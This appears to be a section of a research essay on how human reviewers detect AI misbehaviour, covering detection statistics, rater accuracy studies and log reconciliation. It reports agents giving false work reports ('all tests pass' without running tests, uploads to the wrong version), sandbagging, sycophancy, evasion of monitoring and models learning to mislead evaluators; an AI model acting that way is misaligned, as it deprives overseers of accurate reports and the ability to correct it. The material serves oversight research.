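A rater can always raise sensitivity by flagging more sessions, so a high figure may mean only that the rater is quick to flag. Signal detection theory separates this readiness from the ability to tell good sessions from bad. In its simplest form, the theory assumes that each session gives the rater an impression of how suspicious it is. Sessions with the behaviour look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The rater flags every session above some threshold. Ability is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations:

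d′ = z(share of bad sessions flagged) − z(share of clean sessions flagged)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The threshold has its own measure, which is positive for a reluctant flagger and negative for an eager one:

c = −½ [z(share of bad sessions flagged) + z(share of clean sessions flagged)]

The next table compares the rater above, called A, with a second rater, B.

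| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 100 | 60 | 85 |
| False alarms, out of 100 | 5 | 20 |
| z of the hit rate | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| z of the false alarm rate | −1.64 | −0.84 |
| Ability, d′ | 1.90 | 1.88 |
| Threshold, c | 0.70 | −0.10 |

The raters are equally good at telling the sessions apart. B catches 25 more cases because B flags on weaker evidence, and A could get nearly the same results by doing the same. If the team only wants more flags, training A to read better would be the wrong remedy.

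Overall accuracy is a poor way to compare A and B because it depends on how common the behaviour is. B is right about 82.5% of the test sessions and A about 77.5%. But if only 1% of sessions contained the behaviour, A would be right about 95% and B about 80%, because B's extra false alarms would outnumber its extra hits.

The right threshold depends on how much harm a miss would do and how many false alarms the team can check. METR estimated that it could handle false alarms on about 5% of clean runs during an evaluation. At that rate, its best automated monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. Comparing monitors or people at the same false alarm rate is fair even if some flag runs more readily than others.

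To compare human raters at the same rate, a team can ask them to score how suspicious each session is from 0 to 10, then count hits and false alarms at every possible cut-off. The team can also use these counts to check the theory's assumption that both groups follow normal curves with the same spread. The method works only if raters use the whole scale. METR's monitors scored from 0 to 10 but rarely gave scores between the two ends, which left few cut-offs to choose from.

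### When the behaviour is rare

Test sets usually contain far more misbehaviour than ordinary work does. In the study of coding agents, severe overselling and severe evasion of monitoring each occurred in just under 2% of sessions. If prevalence is 1% and rater A reads 10,000 sessions, the results will be as follows:

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 495 | 555 |
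| Not flagged | 40 | 9,405 | 9,445 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 60 of the 555 flags are correct, or about 11%. On the test set, where half the sessions were bad, it was 60 out of 65, or 92%. To make half the flags correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise to about 99.4%. (Even the HIV test in the teaching example would be wrong about half its positive results if one person in 1,000 were infected.)

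Finding the misses takes a lot of work, because only 40 of the 9,445 sessions that nobody flagged contain the behaviour. A team that investigated a random 500 of those sessions would expect to find about two.

### Correcting the flagged share

The raters flagged 5.55% of sessions, more than five times the true rate. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive results is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a correction. It starts from the two sources of flags. If π is the true rate, the flagged share f is

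f = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for π gives

π = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0555 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0055 / 0.55 = 0.01, so the correction recovers the true rate of 1%. The correction doesn't show the team which of the 555 flags are right.

The result is only as good as the error rates that go into it. The Bristol Vaccine Centre, which provides software for the correction, points out that exact values are very hard to obtain. For a rare behaviour, specificity matters most:

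| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 95% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 95.5% | 1.9% |
| 80% | 95% | 0.7% |

If the team's figure for specificity is off by half a percentage point, its estimate of misbehaviour could be almost zero or nearly twice the true rate, depending on the direction of the error. Measuring specificity to within half a point would take about 7,300 sessions that the team knows to be clean. Even if the team knew the error rates perfectly, chance would still give an estimate from 10,000 sessions a 95% interval of roughly 0.2% to 1.8%.

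The correction can also produce impossible answers. If raters had flagged 4% of the sessions, the corrected rate would be −1.8%. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing* explains that a result below zero or above one is inconsistent with the assumed error rates. Here, the raters' specificity on those sessions must have been above 95%. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer. Such raters flag clean and bad sessions equally often, as the five who went by tone did, so their flags contain no information about prevalence.

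### Finding nothing

Suppose a team reads a random sample of 300 transcripts and finds no instances of a behaviour. If 1% of all transcripts contained the behaviour, a sample of this size would contain none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so the team can give 1% as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. A shortcut for calculating this limit is to divide 3 by the number of transcripts. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule to surgeons who haven't yet had a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 cases.

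The 1% limit from the 300 transcripts assumes that readers miss nothing. If they catch 60% of cases, the 1% limit applies only to the cases they would catch, and the limit on all cases is 1% / 0.6, or about 1.7%.

The 60% sensitivity estimate is also uncertain. If it came from readers catching six of ten planted cases, its 95% confidence interval would run from 26% to 88%.

| Share of cases that readers catch | Upper limit from 300 transcripts | Transcripts needed for a limit of 0.1% |
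|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 3,000 |
| 60% | 1.7% | 5,000 |
| 26% | 3.8% | about 11,500 |

Reviewers who report that they found nothing have usually flagged a few transcripts and then dismissed the flags. With a specificity of 95%, readers would flag about 15 of 300 clean transcripts, and a second look might clear them all. It could also clear a real case, so the sensitivity used in the calculation has to be that of the whole procedure, including the decision to drop a flag.

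The limit fails if the team didn't choose the transcripts at random, because the formula treats every bad transcript as equally likely to turn up. A team that reads only short sessions learns little about behaviour that appears after hours of work. A few users can also account for many of the cases, as in the study of coding agents, where one user's sessions supplied almost half the severe cases of monitor evasion. A sample without that user would have missed those cases. If 300 transcripts come from only 30 tasks, and the model behaves the same way each time it repeats a task, the team has in effect 30 observations and a limit of 10%.

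Targeted searches aim to find examples of failures. Anthropic invents scenarios in which a failure would plausibly do harm, runs models through them and has people review the transcripts. Like METR's searches for MALT, this doesn't show how often failures occur in ordinary use or put an upper limit on that rate.

A team with earlier evidence can estimate the rate of misbehaviour as well as its upper limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a Bayesian calculation that includes all the available information. Suppose similar agents have misbehaved in about 2% of sessions, and the team treats this evidence as worth 100 transcripts with two cases. If readers miss nothing, adding 300 clean transcripts gives two cases in 400, so the best estimate is 0.5%, with a 95% chance that the rate is below about 1.2%. The weight of 100 is a judgement, so the team should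 publish it. Using the upper limit in later calculations "to be safe" can also cause errors, for example by doubling the number of incidents the team plans for.

### Majority votes

Several raters can do better than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose nine raters are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent. The probability that at least five of them are right is 73%, so the majority is more reliable than any single rater. If each is right only 40% of the time, that probability falls to 27%, and the majority is less reliable than a single rater.

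This matters because raters can be accurate overall and still be wrong about most of the sessions that count. Someone with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 95% is right about 94% of sessions when the behaviour is rare. Nine such raters voting by majority would catch only 27% of the bad sessions. The team could instead act when fewer than five of them raise a flag:

| Flags needed, out of nine raters | Bad sessions caught | Clean sessions flagged |
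|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 37% |
| 2 | 93% | 7% |
| 3 | 77% | 0.8% |
| 5 (majority) | 27% | 0.003% |

Majority vote works poorly when raters miss most cases but rarely raise false alarms, because two or three independent flags from such raters are already strong evidence.

Even three readers like rater A, who has a sensitivity of 60%, would do better than one. StatsDirect's *Screening Test Errors* describes medical tests that count a patient as positive after two positive results out of three. Applied to the 10,000 sessions, this rule would give about 65 correct flags and 72 false ones. Nearly half the flags would be right, compared with 11% for one reader, but there would be three times as much reading to do.

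All these gains depend on independent errors, but people who read the same misleading message tend to make the same mistake. Suppose that each of nine raters is right 70% of the time on three-quarters of the sessions, but only 30% of the time on the rest, where the model's message misleads them. Each rater is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right 70% of the time, compared with 73% if their errors were independent. Adding more raters hardly helps. A panel of 99 would be right only 75% of the time, compared with 98% if errors were independent, because it would be wrong about almost every misleading session.

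### Estimating errors without known labels

A majority vote counts all raters equally, although some are better than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to estimate each rater's error rates when the true answers are unavailable. Their example was patient records, where observers may make mistakes when noting details.

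The model assumes that each session has one true label, that each rater has fixed error rates, and that raters' errors are independent given the true label. A rater who agrees with the others more often than the rest do is then probably more accurate. Three raters giving yes-or-no labels can produce eight patterns of votes, which provide seven independent frequencies for estimating seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the prevalence. Two raters provide only three independent frequencies for five unknowns, so the method needs at least three raters unless the team adds other assumptions.

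The calculation usually starts from the majority vote and then alternates between two steps:

1. Treat the current labels as correct and estimate each rater's error rates and the prevalence.
2. Use those estimates to calculate the probability of each label for every session. These probabilities become the current labels, and the calculation returns to step 1 until the results settle.

Suppose step 1 gives a prevalence of 20%. It gives rater X a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and raters Y and Z a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%. X flags a session and the other two don't. If the session is bad, the probability of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is clean, the probability is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032. Weighting these by the prevalence gives

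0.2 × 0.144 / (0.2 × 0.144 + 0.8 × 0.032) = 0.53

The session is slightly more likely to be bad than clean, although most raters passed it. In the next round, it counts as 0.53 of a bad session and 0.47 of a clean one.

The model would fit the votes equally well if every label were reversed and the most accurate raters were treated as the least accurate. It therefore needs an assumption, usually that raters are right more often than not. If the raters are mostly wrong, the model can produce the wrong labels and estimate that the raters are mostly right.

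The method also fails if raters share a bias. Suppose the five raters who went by tone label another 100 sessions, but one of them now reads the logs and gets every label right. The other four always agree with each other, and this fifth rater agrees with them half the time. These votes fit best if the four never make a mistake and the fifth is guessing, so the method would give no weight to the rater who got every label right.

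More ratings of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in this wrong answer, but labels known to be correct can expose the mistake. If the team checked ten of the 100 sessions against the logs, it would find, on average, that the four raters were wrong about five of them and the fifth rater was right about all ten.

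## How well people detect problems in AI-written text

In tests where researchers already knew the right answers, people's accuracy in judging AI-written text ranged from one mistake in 300 articles to barely better than guessing. Much of the difference comes from what the readers were asked to do. Some had to decide whether a machine wrote an article, while others had to find an error in a message to a patient, notice flattery or work out why a model wrote a particular sentence.

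Readers miss problems for three reasons, which the fifty-file case can illustrate. The text may lack the evidence, as when a rater sees only the assistant's messages and the batch call appears only in the log. The reader may overlook the evidence, for example by skimming past the batch call in a log of several thousand lines. Or the reader may misread the evidence, for example by taking the batch call for a harmless preparatory step.

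A researcher can find out which of these happened by giving more help to a reader who missed the problem.

| Cause | Help to give | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The rest of the record | The reader finds the problem only with the fuller record. |
| Overlooked evidence | A pointer to the relevant lines, without comment | The reader sees the problem at once. |
| Misread evidence | An explanation of what the lines mean | The reader had already seen the lines, and changes the label only after the explanation. |

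The experiments below mostly lack this kind of follow-up, so the causes have to come from their designs and from what the readers wrote.

### Telling AI articles from human ones

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, reported the best detection scores. They paid freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words and say whether a person or a language model had written each one. Every batch contained 30 human articles and 30 AI articles with matching titles, so guessing would be right about half the time.

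Four of the readers rarely or never used language models for writing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and just over half of the human ones, which is close to chance. Five others, who often used language models for writing or editing, flagged 93% of the AI articles in the same batch and only 3% of the human ones. The two groups scored about 0.1 and 3.3 on d′, a measure of detection ability. Their confidence was much closer, at 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5, so choosing raters by confidence would hardly have separated the two groups.

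Both groups read the same articles, and everyone had to highlight clues and write a paragraph explaining each decision. The inexperienced readers misread the clues they found. They treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and they thought people were more likely than models to write grammatically. The experienced readers knew which words and sentence patterns models overuse.

The five experienced readers then judged four more batches, including articles from newer models and articles the researchers had tried to disguise. The table gives, for four of the five batches, the share of AI articles each reader caught and, in brackets, the share of human articles they wrongly flagged. All of the models tested are now old.

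| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-pro | o1-pro, made to sound human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% (3%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (7%) | 90% (23%) |
| 2 | 97% (0%) | 80% (30%) | 90% (10%) | 87% (10%) |
| 3 | 87% (7%) | 100% (0%) | 17% (0%) | 0% (3%) |
| 4 | 90% (7%) | 97% (13%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| 5 | 93% (0%) | 93% (7%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) |
| Majority | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

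The majority vote was wrong about one article in 300, while every individual reader made more mistakes. Reader 3 relied too much on signs of informality and missed every AI article in the last batch. Reader 1 wrongly flagged seven of the 30 human articles in that batch. The vote corrected these mistakes because the readers made different ones.

The main weakness is the small number of readers. Russell and colleagues found one excellent reader in their first group of five, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. This is good evidence that such readers exist, but five are too few to show how common the skill is among people who use language models for writing.

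Health professionals did worse on a similar task. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, Kaur and colleagues asked 49 professionals to identify whether GPT-3.5 or a doctor had written each of 20 replies to patients, with ten from each. They recognised 73% of the GPT replies but also took half of the doctors' replies for AI. Overall they were right about 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The study used only 20 short replies, and all the AI replies came from one old model.

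People can also do well at judging where a transcript came from. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025), the human baseline did better than the models at telling whether transcripts came from evaluations or from ordinary use. The clues are probably in the text here too, such as an artificial scenario or a question with one checkable answer. A rater who recognises a test still has to work out whether the model cheated on it.

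### Finding errors in messages to patients

In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), doctors did badly at catching errors in drafts they were about to send. Twenty primary care doctors answered 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained factual inaccuracies or omissions that could harm the patient. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the researchers checked whether the doctors' edits removed these errors.

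Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately. Both ranges seem to cover the four faulty drafts. If so, seven to nine doctors sent each one unedited, and at least four more edited it but left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer found the problem. Similarly, a rater's comments on a transcript may show only that the rater read some of it.

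This task has no chance level, because a doctor who rewrote every draft from scratch could remove all four errors without noticing any of them, and one who sent every draft unread would remove none. Separating detection from a general habit of rewriting would require comparing the changes to the faulty drafts with the changes to the 14 sound ones.

The doctors probably missed errors for more than one reason. An omission is harder to notice than a wrong statement because the reader has to think of what should be there. Raters have the same difficulty when an agent skips a step. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe, which may have made them read less critically, but they may also have thought so because they hadn't noticed the errors.

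The study is small, and all the doctors worked in one hospital system. If 13 out of 20 doctors missed an error, the 95% interval for the share of doctors in general who would miss it runs from about 43% to 82%. The study also included only four errors, so one unusually hard case could change the result a good deal.

### Noticing flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than they deserve. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people in the United States discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI system for eight rounds. One version of the system took the participant's side and the other disapproved of their actions. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated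 its replies about 9% better.

Participants often described the agreeable version as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They made such remarks about equally often whichever version they had used (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Stanford University (2026) concluded from this that users could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable.

That claim goes further than the evidence. Participants described their impressions and rated the AI, but they did not have to decide whether it was flattering them, so there is no detection score to compare with chance. The comparison version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so both versions' verdicts were set before the participant typed anything. People who called either version objective were therefore mistaken, but equal numbers of such mistakes don't show that the two versions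 seemed alike.

Each participant also used only one version of the AI. When an AI agrees with someone about an argument, it may be flattering them or they may be right, and a single conversation rarely contains enough evidence to tell. A participant who could have presented the same quarrel from the other person's side might have seen the AI take that side instead. Missing evidence therefore explains a large part of the failure to detect flattery, and the rest came from people mistaking agreement for fairness.

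A better test of detection would include a neutral version, but this is difficult because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as mild approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) has people work directly with four versions, ranging from objective to strongly sycophantic. Asking users to rank such versions by how sycophantic they are would show how strong the flattery has to be before they notice it.

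Some users notice sycophancy without help. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of sycophancy in ChatGPT. About 9% of the discussions expressed serious concern, for example about support for harmful thoughts, and about 1% described a loss of trust in ChatGPT's feedback. Other users liked being validated. People who post about sycophancy have already noticed it, so these figures don't measure how many users never do.

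### Following a model's reasoning

Raters often read a model's reasoning to find out why it did something. One skill this requires is telling which earlier sentences influenced a later one. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this skill in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, two open models that are now old, on 15 easy maths problems.

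The researchers established the correct answers by experiment:

1. They chose a target sentence in the reasoning.
2. They deleted one earlier sentence and kept everything else.
3. They had the model write the target sentence again, with settings that removed random variation.
4. If the new sentence meant something clearly different, they counted the deleted one as an influence.

Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question listed four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target sentence, and showed how the target sentence would begin without that influence. The readers averaged 29%, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best reader got 48%. Degrees in science or technology, experience with AI, and spending longer on a question made no difference.

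One example shows why the task is so hard. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When the researchers deleted it, the model moved on to something else. The more obvious choice is an earlier sentence that repeats the 60 metres, but deleting that one made no such difference, presumably because the model could still get the figure from the problem.

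The example also shows the test's main weakness. Deleting a sentence shows whether it was necessary, but the model may have used a sentence that wasn't. If a fact appears in two places, deleting either copy may change nothing, in which case the test counts neither as an influence. A reader who picks the sentence about 60 metres is marked wrong, despite giving a sensible account of where the figure came from.

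Even so, the readers were not just guessing. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them chose the same answer, but that answer was right on only ten. (The abstract gives 42% for these questions, but the results give 40%, which matches ten out of 25.) They scored 21% on the questions about Qwen3-32B, and with 80 readers that is too far below the 25% expected from guessing to be bad luck. The text was leading them to the same wrong conclusions. They did better on DeepSeek-R1, at 38%.

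The readers went wrong for two reasons, and reading more slowly would not fix either. The text lacks the evidence needed to settle the question, which the researchers could get only by rerunning the model. The readers also misinterpreted the text they had, because they read its sentences as they would a person's explanation, while the model used them differently.

### What remains of an earlier result

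A widely discussed experiment seemed to show that ordinary training makes models better at fooling reviewers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people, or software imitating people, rate highly.

In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after reading the model's choice and its argument. In the other, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Each task had two possible verdicts, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. The researchers tried two kinds of reward for the reading task, one based on general preferences between chatbots and one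 based on judgements of answers to similar questions.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | All verdicts wrong, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 47% and 70% | 41% and 48% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41% and 65% | 43% and 59% |
| Programming | 30% and 48% | 31% and 46% |

After the model's training, the evaluators performed at chance or worse on the reading questions. Their effort had not dropped. They spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests, but the faulty programs often passed all of them. Those programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

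Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious flaws in the training. The software that scored the reading answers did not receive the passage, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. The model being trained received a passage cut so short that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, it lacked the information needed to answer. In those cases, the model could learn to sound convincing but not to answer correctly. On the programming task, a limit had cut off roughly a third of the problems.

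Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the reading experiments with a newer model, full passages and some other fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original had shown no improvement. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers. They object that this experiment provides little evidence of how often normal training does so.

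A flaw in how the models learned does not make the measurements of the evaluators wrong. People accepted around two-thirds of the persuasive but false arguments, even though they had the passage. But the passages averaged 3,750 words, about five times what a person can read in the three minutes allowed. The table's results for the reading task may therefore largely reflect evidence that people overlooked. An auditor with an afternoon for the same passage might do far better, though the experiment doesn't show how much better.

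### Tired readers, rare problems and fluent text

Experiments are usually short and use texts that often contain problems, while real reviewers can read for days and find almost nothing. Both differences could make real reviewers miss more of the problems, but the experiments above provide little evidence of how many more.

Fatigue is the least tested of the possible influences. The questions about reasoning took about an hour, and the doctors had 18 messages, but neither experiment randomly assigned people to short and long shifts. A team could test for fatigue by randomly assigning raters to see the same planted cases early or late in their workload, which would separate fatigue from the difficulty of the cases. Including clean sessions would also show whether tired raters get worse at detecting problems or only become more reluctant to flag them.

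When problems are rare, readers may be less willing to flag them, even when alert. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that people searching images for targets missed a larger share of the targets when few images contained one. Signal detection theory gives a reason to expect the same with transcripts. Suppose a rater has an ability of d′ = 1.9 and chooses the threshold that maximizes the number of correct labels.

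| Sessions with a problem | Problems caught | Clean sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test of AI articles | 83% | 17% |
| 22%, as in the patient messages | 61% | 5% |
| 1% | 7% | 0.04% |

When false alarms would far outnumber correct flags, a rater who wants a high share of correct labels should hardly ever flag, even though their ability to detect problems hasn't changed. Real raters may not shift this far, but a team that pays or praises them for overall accuracy encourages them to. Sensitivity measured on a test set where half the items have problems may then be much higher than sensitivity in ordinary work.

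People can also give up sooner when the target is rare. After 50 clean transcripts, a rater has little reason to expect a problem in the last thousand lines of the next one. Results from image searches are a poor guide to the size of this effect, because a person can scan an image in seconds, while a transcript may take hours. The experiments on articles, patient messages and reasoning each used a single fixed mix of cases, so they can't show how readers would have done with a rarer target.

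There is more evidence about trust in well-written text, although much of it concerns tone or agreement. Cheng and colleagues ran two further experiments in which people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read one reply about it. In the first, the reply sounded either warm or machine-like. Its tone had no significant effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right, but its verdict had a large effect. In the second, some people were told that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI trusted the writer less and rated the reply lower, but the reply swayed them just as much.

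So reminding raters that a machine wrote the text may do little to protect them. Neither experiment isolated the effect of fluency, because the AI wrote every reply and all of them read smoothly. The arguments in the RLHF experiment became more consistent and convincing after training, but their content changed along with their style. A proper test would put the same error in a clumsy version and a polished one and compare how many readers caught it, which none of the experiments described here did.

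### Which results carry over to transcript review

Experienced readers' success at identifying AI-written articles is the result most easily misapplied to transcript review. Raters already know that a model wrote the messages, and knowing which words models overuse doesn't help them decide whether "all tests passed" is true. The way those readers learned may carry over, however. In their daily work they had seen a lot of text that they knew came from a model, so they could learn which features were typical of it. Raters who look for misconduct seldom find out whether they were right, and without that feedback they can rely on the wrong clues for years.

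Reading a model's reasoning can still help raters detect problems. If a model writes that it will fail a test on purpose, a rater can recognise the plan without knowing which earlier sentence produced it, and METR's automated judges needed the reasoning to spot sandbagging. The result on reasoning matters when an auditor explains why something happened, for example by saying the model broke a rule because it had misunderstood the third instruction. Such an explanation can convince everyone who reads the transcript and still be wrong. An auditor who can rerun the model without that instruction should do so before relying on the explanation.

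It is hard to say whether raters would do better or worse than the doctors. Raters only have to find errors, while the doctors had to do so as part of their main job of answering patients. But the doctors were reading short messages about their own field, and many raters review long sessions on subjects they know less well.

Raters also differ from the people in the sycophancy experiments because the model is flattering someone else, which could make the flattery easier to see. But when a user describes a quarrel, a rater who has only the user's account is no better able than the AI was to judge who was in the wrong.

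Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined many experiments and found that people without special training or aids are only slightly better than chance at telling other people's lies from truths. This is a good reason to distrust a rater who claims to have a feel for dishonesty, but the finding does not measure how well people detect deception by AI. Participants judged human speakers, often by their voice or manner, and usually could not check the claims. A rater with a complete log can ignore the manner and check whether the model did what it reported.

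The programming task comes closest to reviewing a coding agent, since the evaluators could run the code instead of relying on the model's claims. They still accepted nearly half of the faulty programs after training. But each evaluator judged one short program against a written problem, while an agent's session may include dozens of edits, failed commands and changes of plan. A program that works can also come from a session in which the agent deleted a test or ignored an instruction.

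## Improving detection by human reviewers

The right remedy depends on whether reviewers lacked the evidence, overlooked it or misread it. Fuller logs can help reviewers who lacked the evidence, but those who skimmed the logs they had need to read more carefully.

### Reconciling claims with the log

When the text lacks the evidence, reviewers need the tool-call log and a way to compare it with the text. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) found that across 5,115 coding sessions, agents' closing reports referred to about 9% of their actions on average. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. A report should be shorter than the log, but a reviewer who reads only the report sees little of what the agent did.

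The claims that agents do make are often unreliable. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). Many of these claims accompanied real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. A reviewer who checked only that the agent had done work would have accepted the report.

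Reconciling a report with the log takes four steps:

1. List every claim that the log could confirm or contradict, including claims that the agent left something alone.
2. Find the log entry that would support each claim.
3. Check what the entry acted on, what result it returned and where it came in the order of events.
4. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. Then go through the log in the other direction and note any important action that the agent didn't report.

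Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a booking program, run all the tests and upload the fix to the "release" version of the code. The log has six entries:

| Entry | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the bookings file | Contents returned |
| 2 | Run all 215 tests | 212 pass, 3 fail |
| 3 | Edit the calendar file | Saved |
| 4 | Run the 18 calendar tests | 18 pass |
| 5 | Edit the bookings file | Saved |
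| 6 | Upload the changes to the "draft" version | Succeeded |

The agent reports that it edited the calendar file and fixed the bug, that all tests pass, that it uploaded the fix to the release version, and that it didn't touch the payments file.

| Claim | Relevant entries | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the calendar file | 3 | Supported |
| Fixed the bug | 3 and 4 | Unsupported, unless one of the 18 tests covers the bug |
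| All tests pass | 2 and 4 | Unsupported. The only full run came before the edits and had three failures. |
| Uploaded the fix to the release version | 6 | Contradicted. The upload went to the draft version. |
| Did not touch the payments file | None | Supported, if the log is complete |

A reviewer who goes through the log in the other direction finds entry 5, where the agent changed the bookings file after its last test. The agent uploaded this untested change and never mentioned it.

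An unsupported claim may still be true. All 215 tests might pass by now, and running them would show whether they do. Yang and colleagues didn't count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had skipped a test. They also accepted claims about ordinary side effects. If installing a package normally creates a file, and the installation succeeded, the agent can say that the file exists without checking separately. A team should write such rules into its rubric, or careful reviewers will disagree about these cases.

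Claims about outcomes need the most care, because the reviewer has to find the action that verified the outcome, and there may not be one. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, the agent reported "All tests pass", but its commands had only searched the text of the test files and never run a test. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check, but the check applied to the previous version.

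Software can do some of the matching. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a script that compares an agent's account of its tool calls with logs that the agent can read but not change. It gives the example of an agent that reported a search in Montreal when its call had specified Ashburn. Denying the agent write access to the logs also makes it harder to produce falsified entries like those in the Hugging Face incident.

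A script like this can't check whether a result supports a conclusion. A language model can be used for this, but it may accept unsupported claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a person recheck a sample of claims that a model had checked. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the person found unsupported. Reviewers should therefore open the matching entry themselves, at least for claims that will decide whether someone accepts the work.

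### What a complete log leaves open

Reviewers can tell from the log of the booking session that the agent uploaded its work to the wrong version, but not whether the agent knew this. A wrong answer also looks the same in a log whether the model did its best or failed on purpose. To detect deliberate underperformance, reviewers need evidence from outside the session, such as whether the same model does much better under other conditions.

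Researchers have studied how much different kinds of access help auditors by using auditing games, in which one team plants a problem and another tries to find it without knowing the answer. Marks and colleagues asked teams to find a model's hidden objective (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Taylor, Black and colleagues asked auditors to pick out underperforming models from a group that also contained harmless ones (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). Shenoy, Zang and colleagues had auditors look for sabotage in the full records of research projects (*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, 2026).

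| Audit | What the auditors had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, limited access | Messages to the model and its replies | Did not find the hidden objective |
| Marks and colleagues, fuller access | The model's weights (its learned parameters) and training data | Found it |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase one | Transcripts, freedom to prompt the models, tools that read internal activity, 160 person-hours | Classified one model in five correctly |
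| Taylor and colleagues, phase two | Permission to train the models, 80 more person-hours | Classified two in five correctly |
| Shenoy and colleagues | Full logs, code, AI assistance, freedom to run experiments, 90 minutes per audit | Caught 51% of sabotage at a 31% false alarm rate |

The result for Marks and colleagues comes from *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The result suggests that fuller access helps, but only one team had limited access, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. Marks and colleagues' game also had no harmless models built to attract suspicion, which Taylor and colleagues added to theirs. Without such models, a game can show that auditors find a real problem, but not how often they would report one that doesn't exist.

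Wrongly suspecting harmless models was a large part of the problem. Taylor and colleagues' auditors examined two underperforming models and three harmless ones. In phase one, they mainly read transcripts, by hand and with AI tools, and tested whether different prompts raised a model's scores. They found nothing suspicious in the transcripts of one underperforming model, called Cedar, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They put the chance that Cedar was underperforming at 25%, compared with over 90% for each of the three harmless models. They classified one of the five models correctly, whereas calling all five harmless would have been correct for three.

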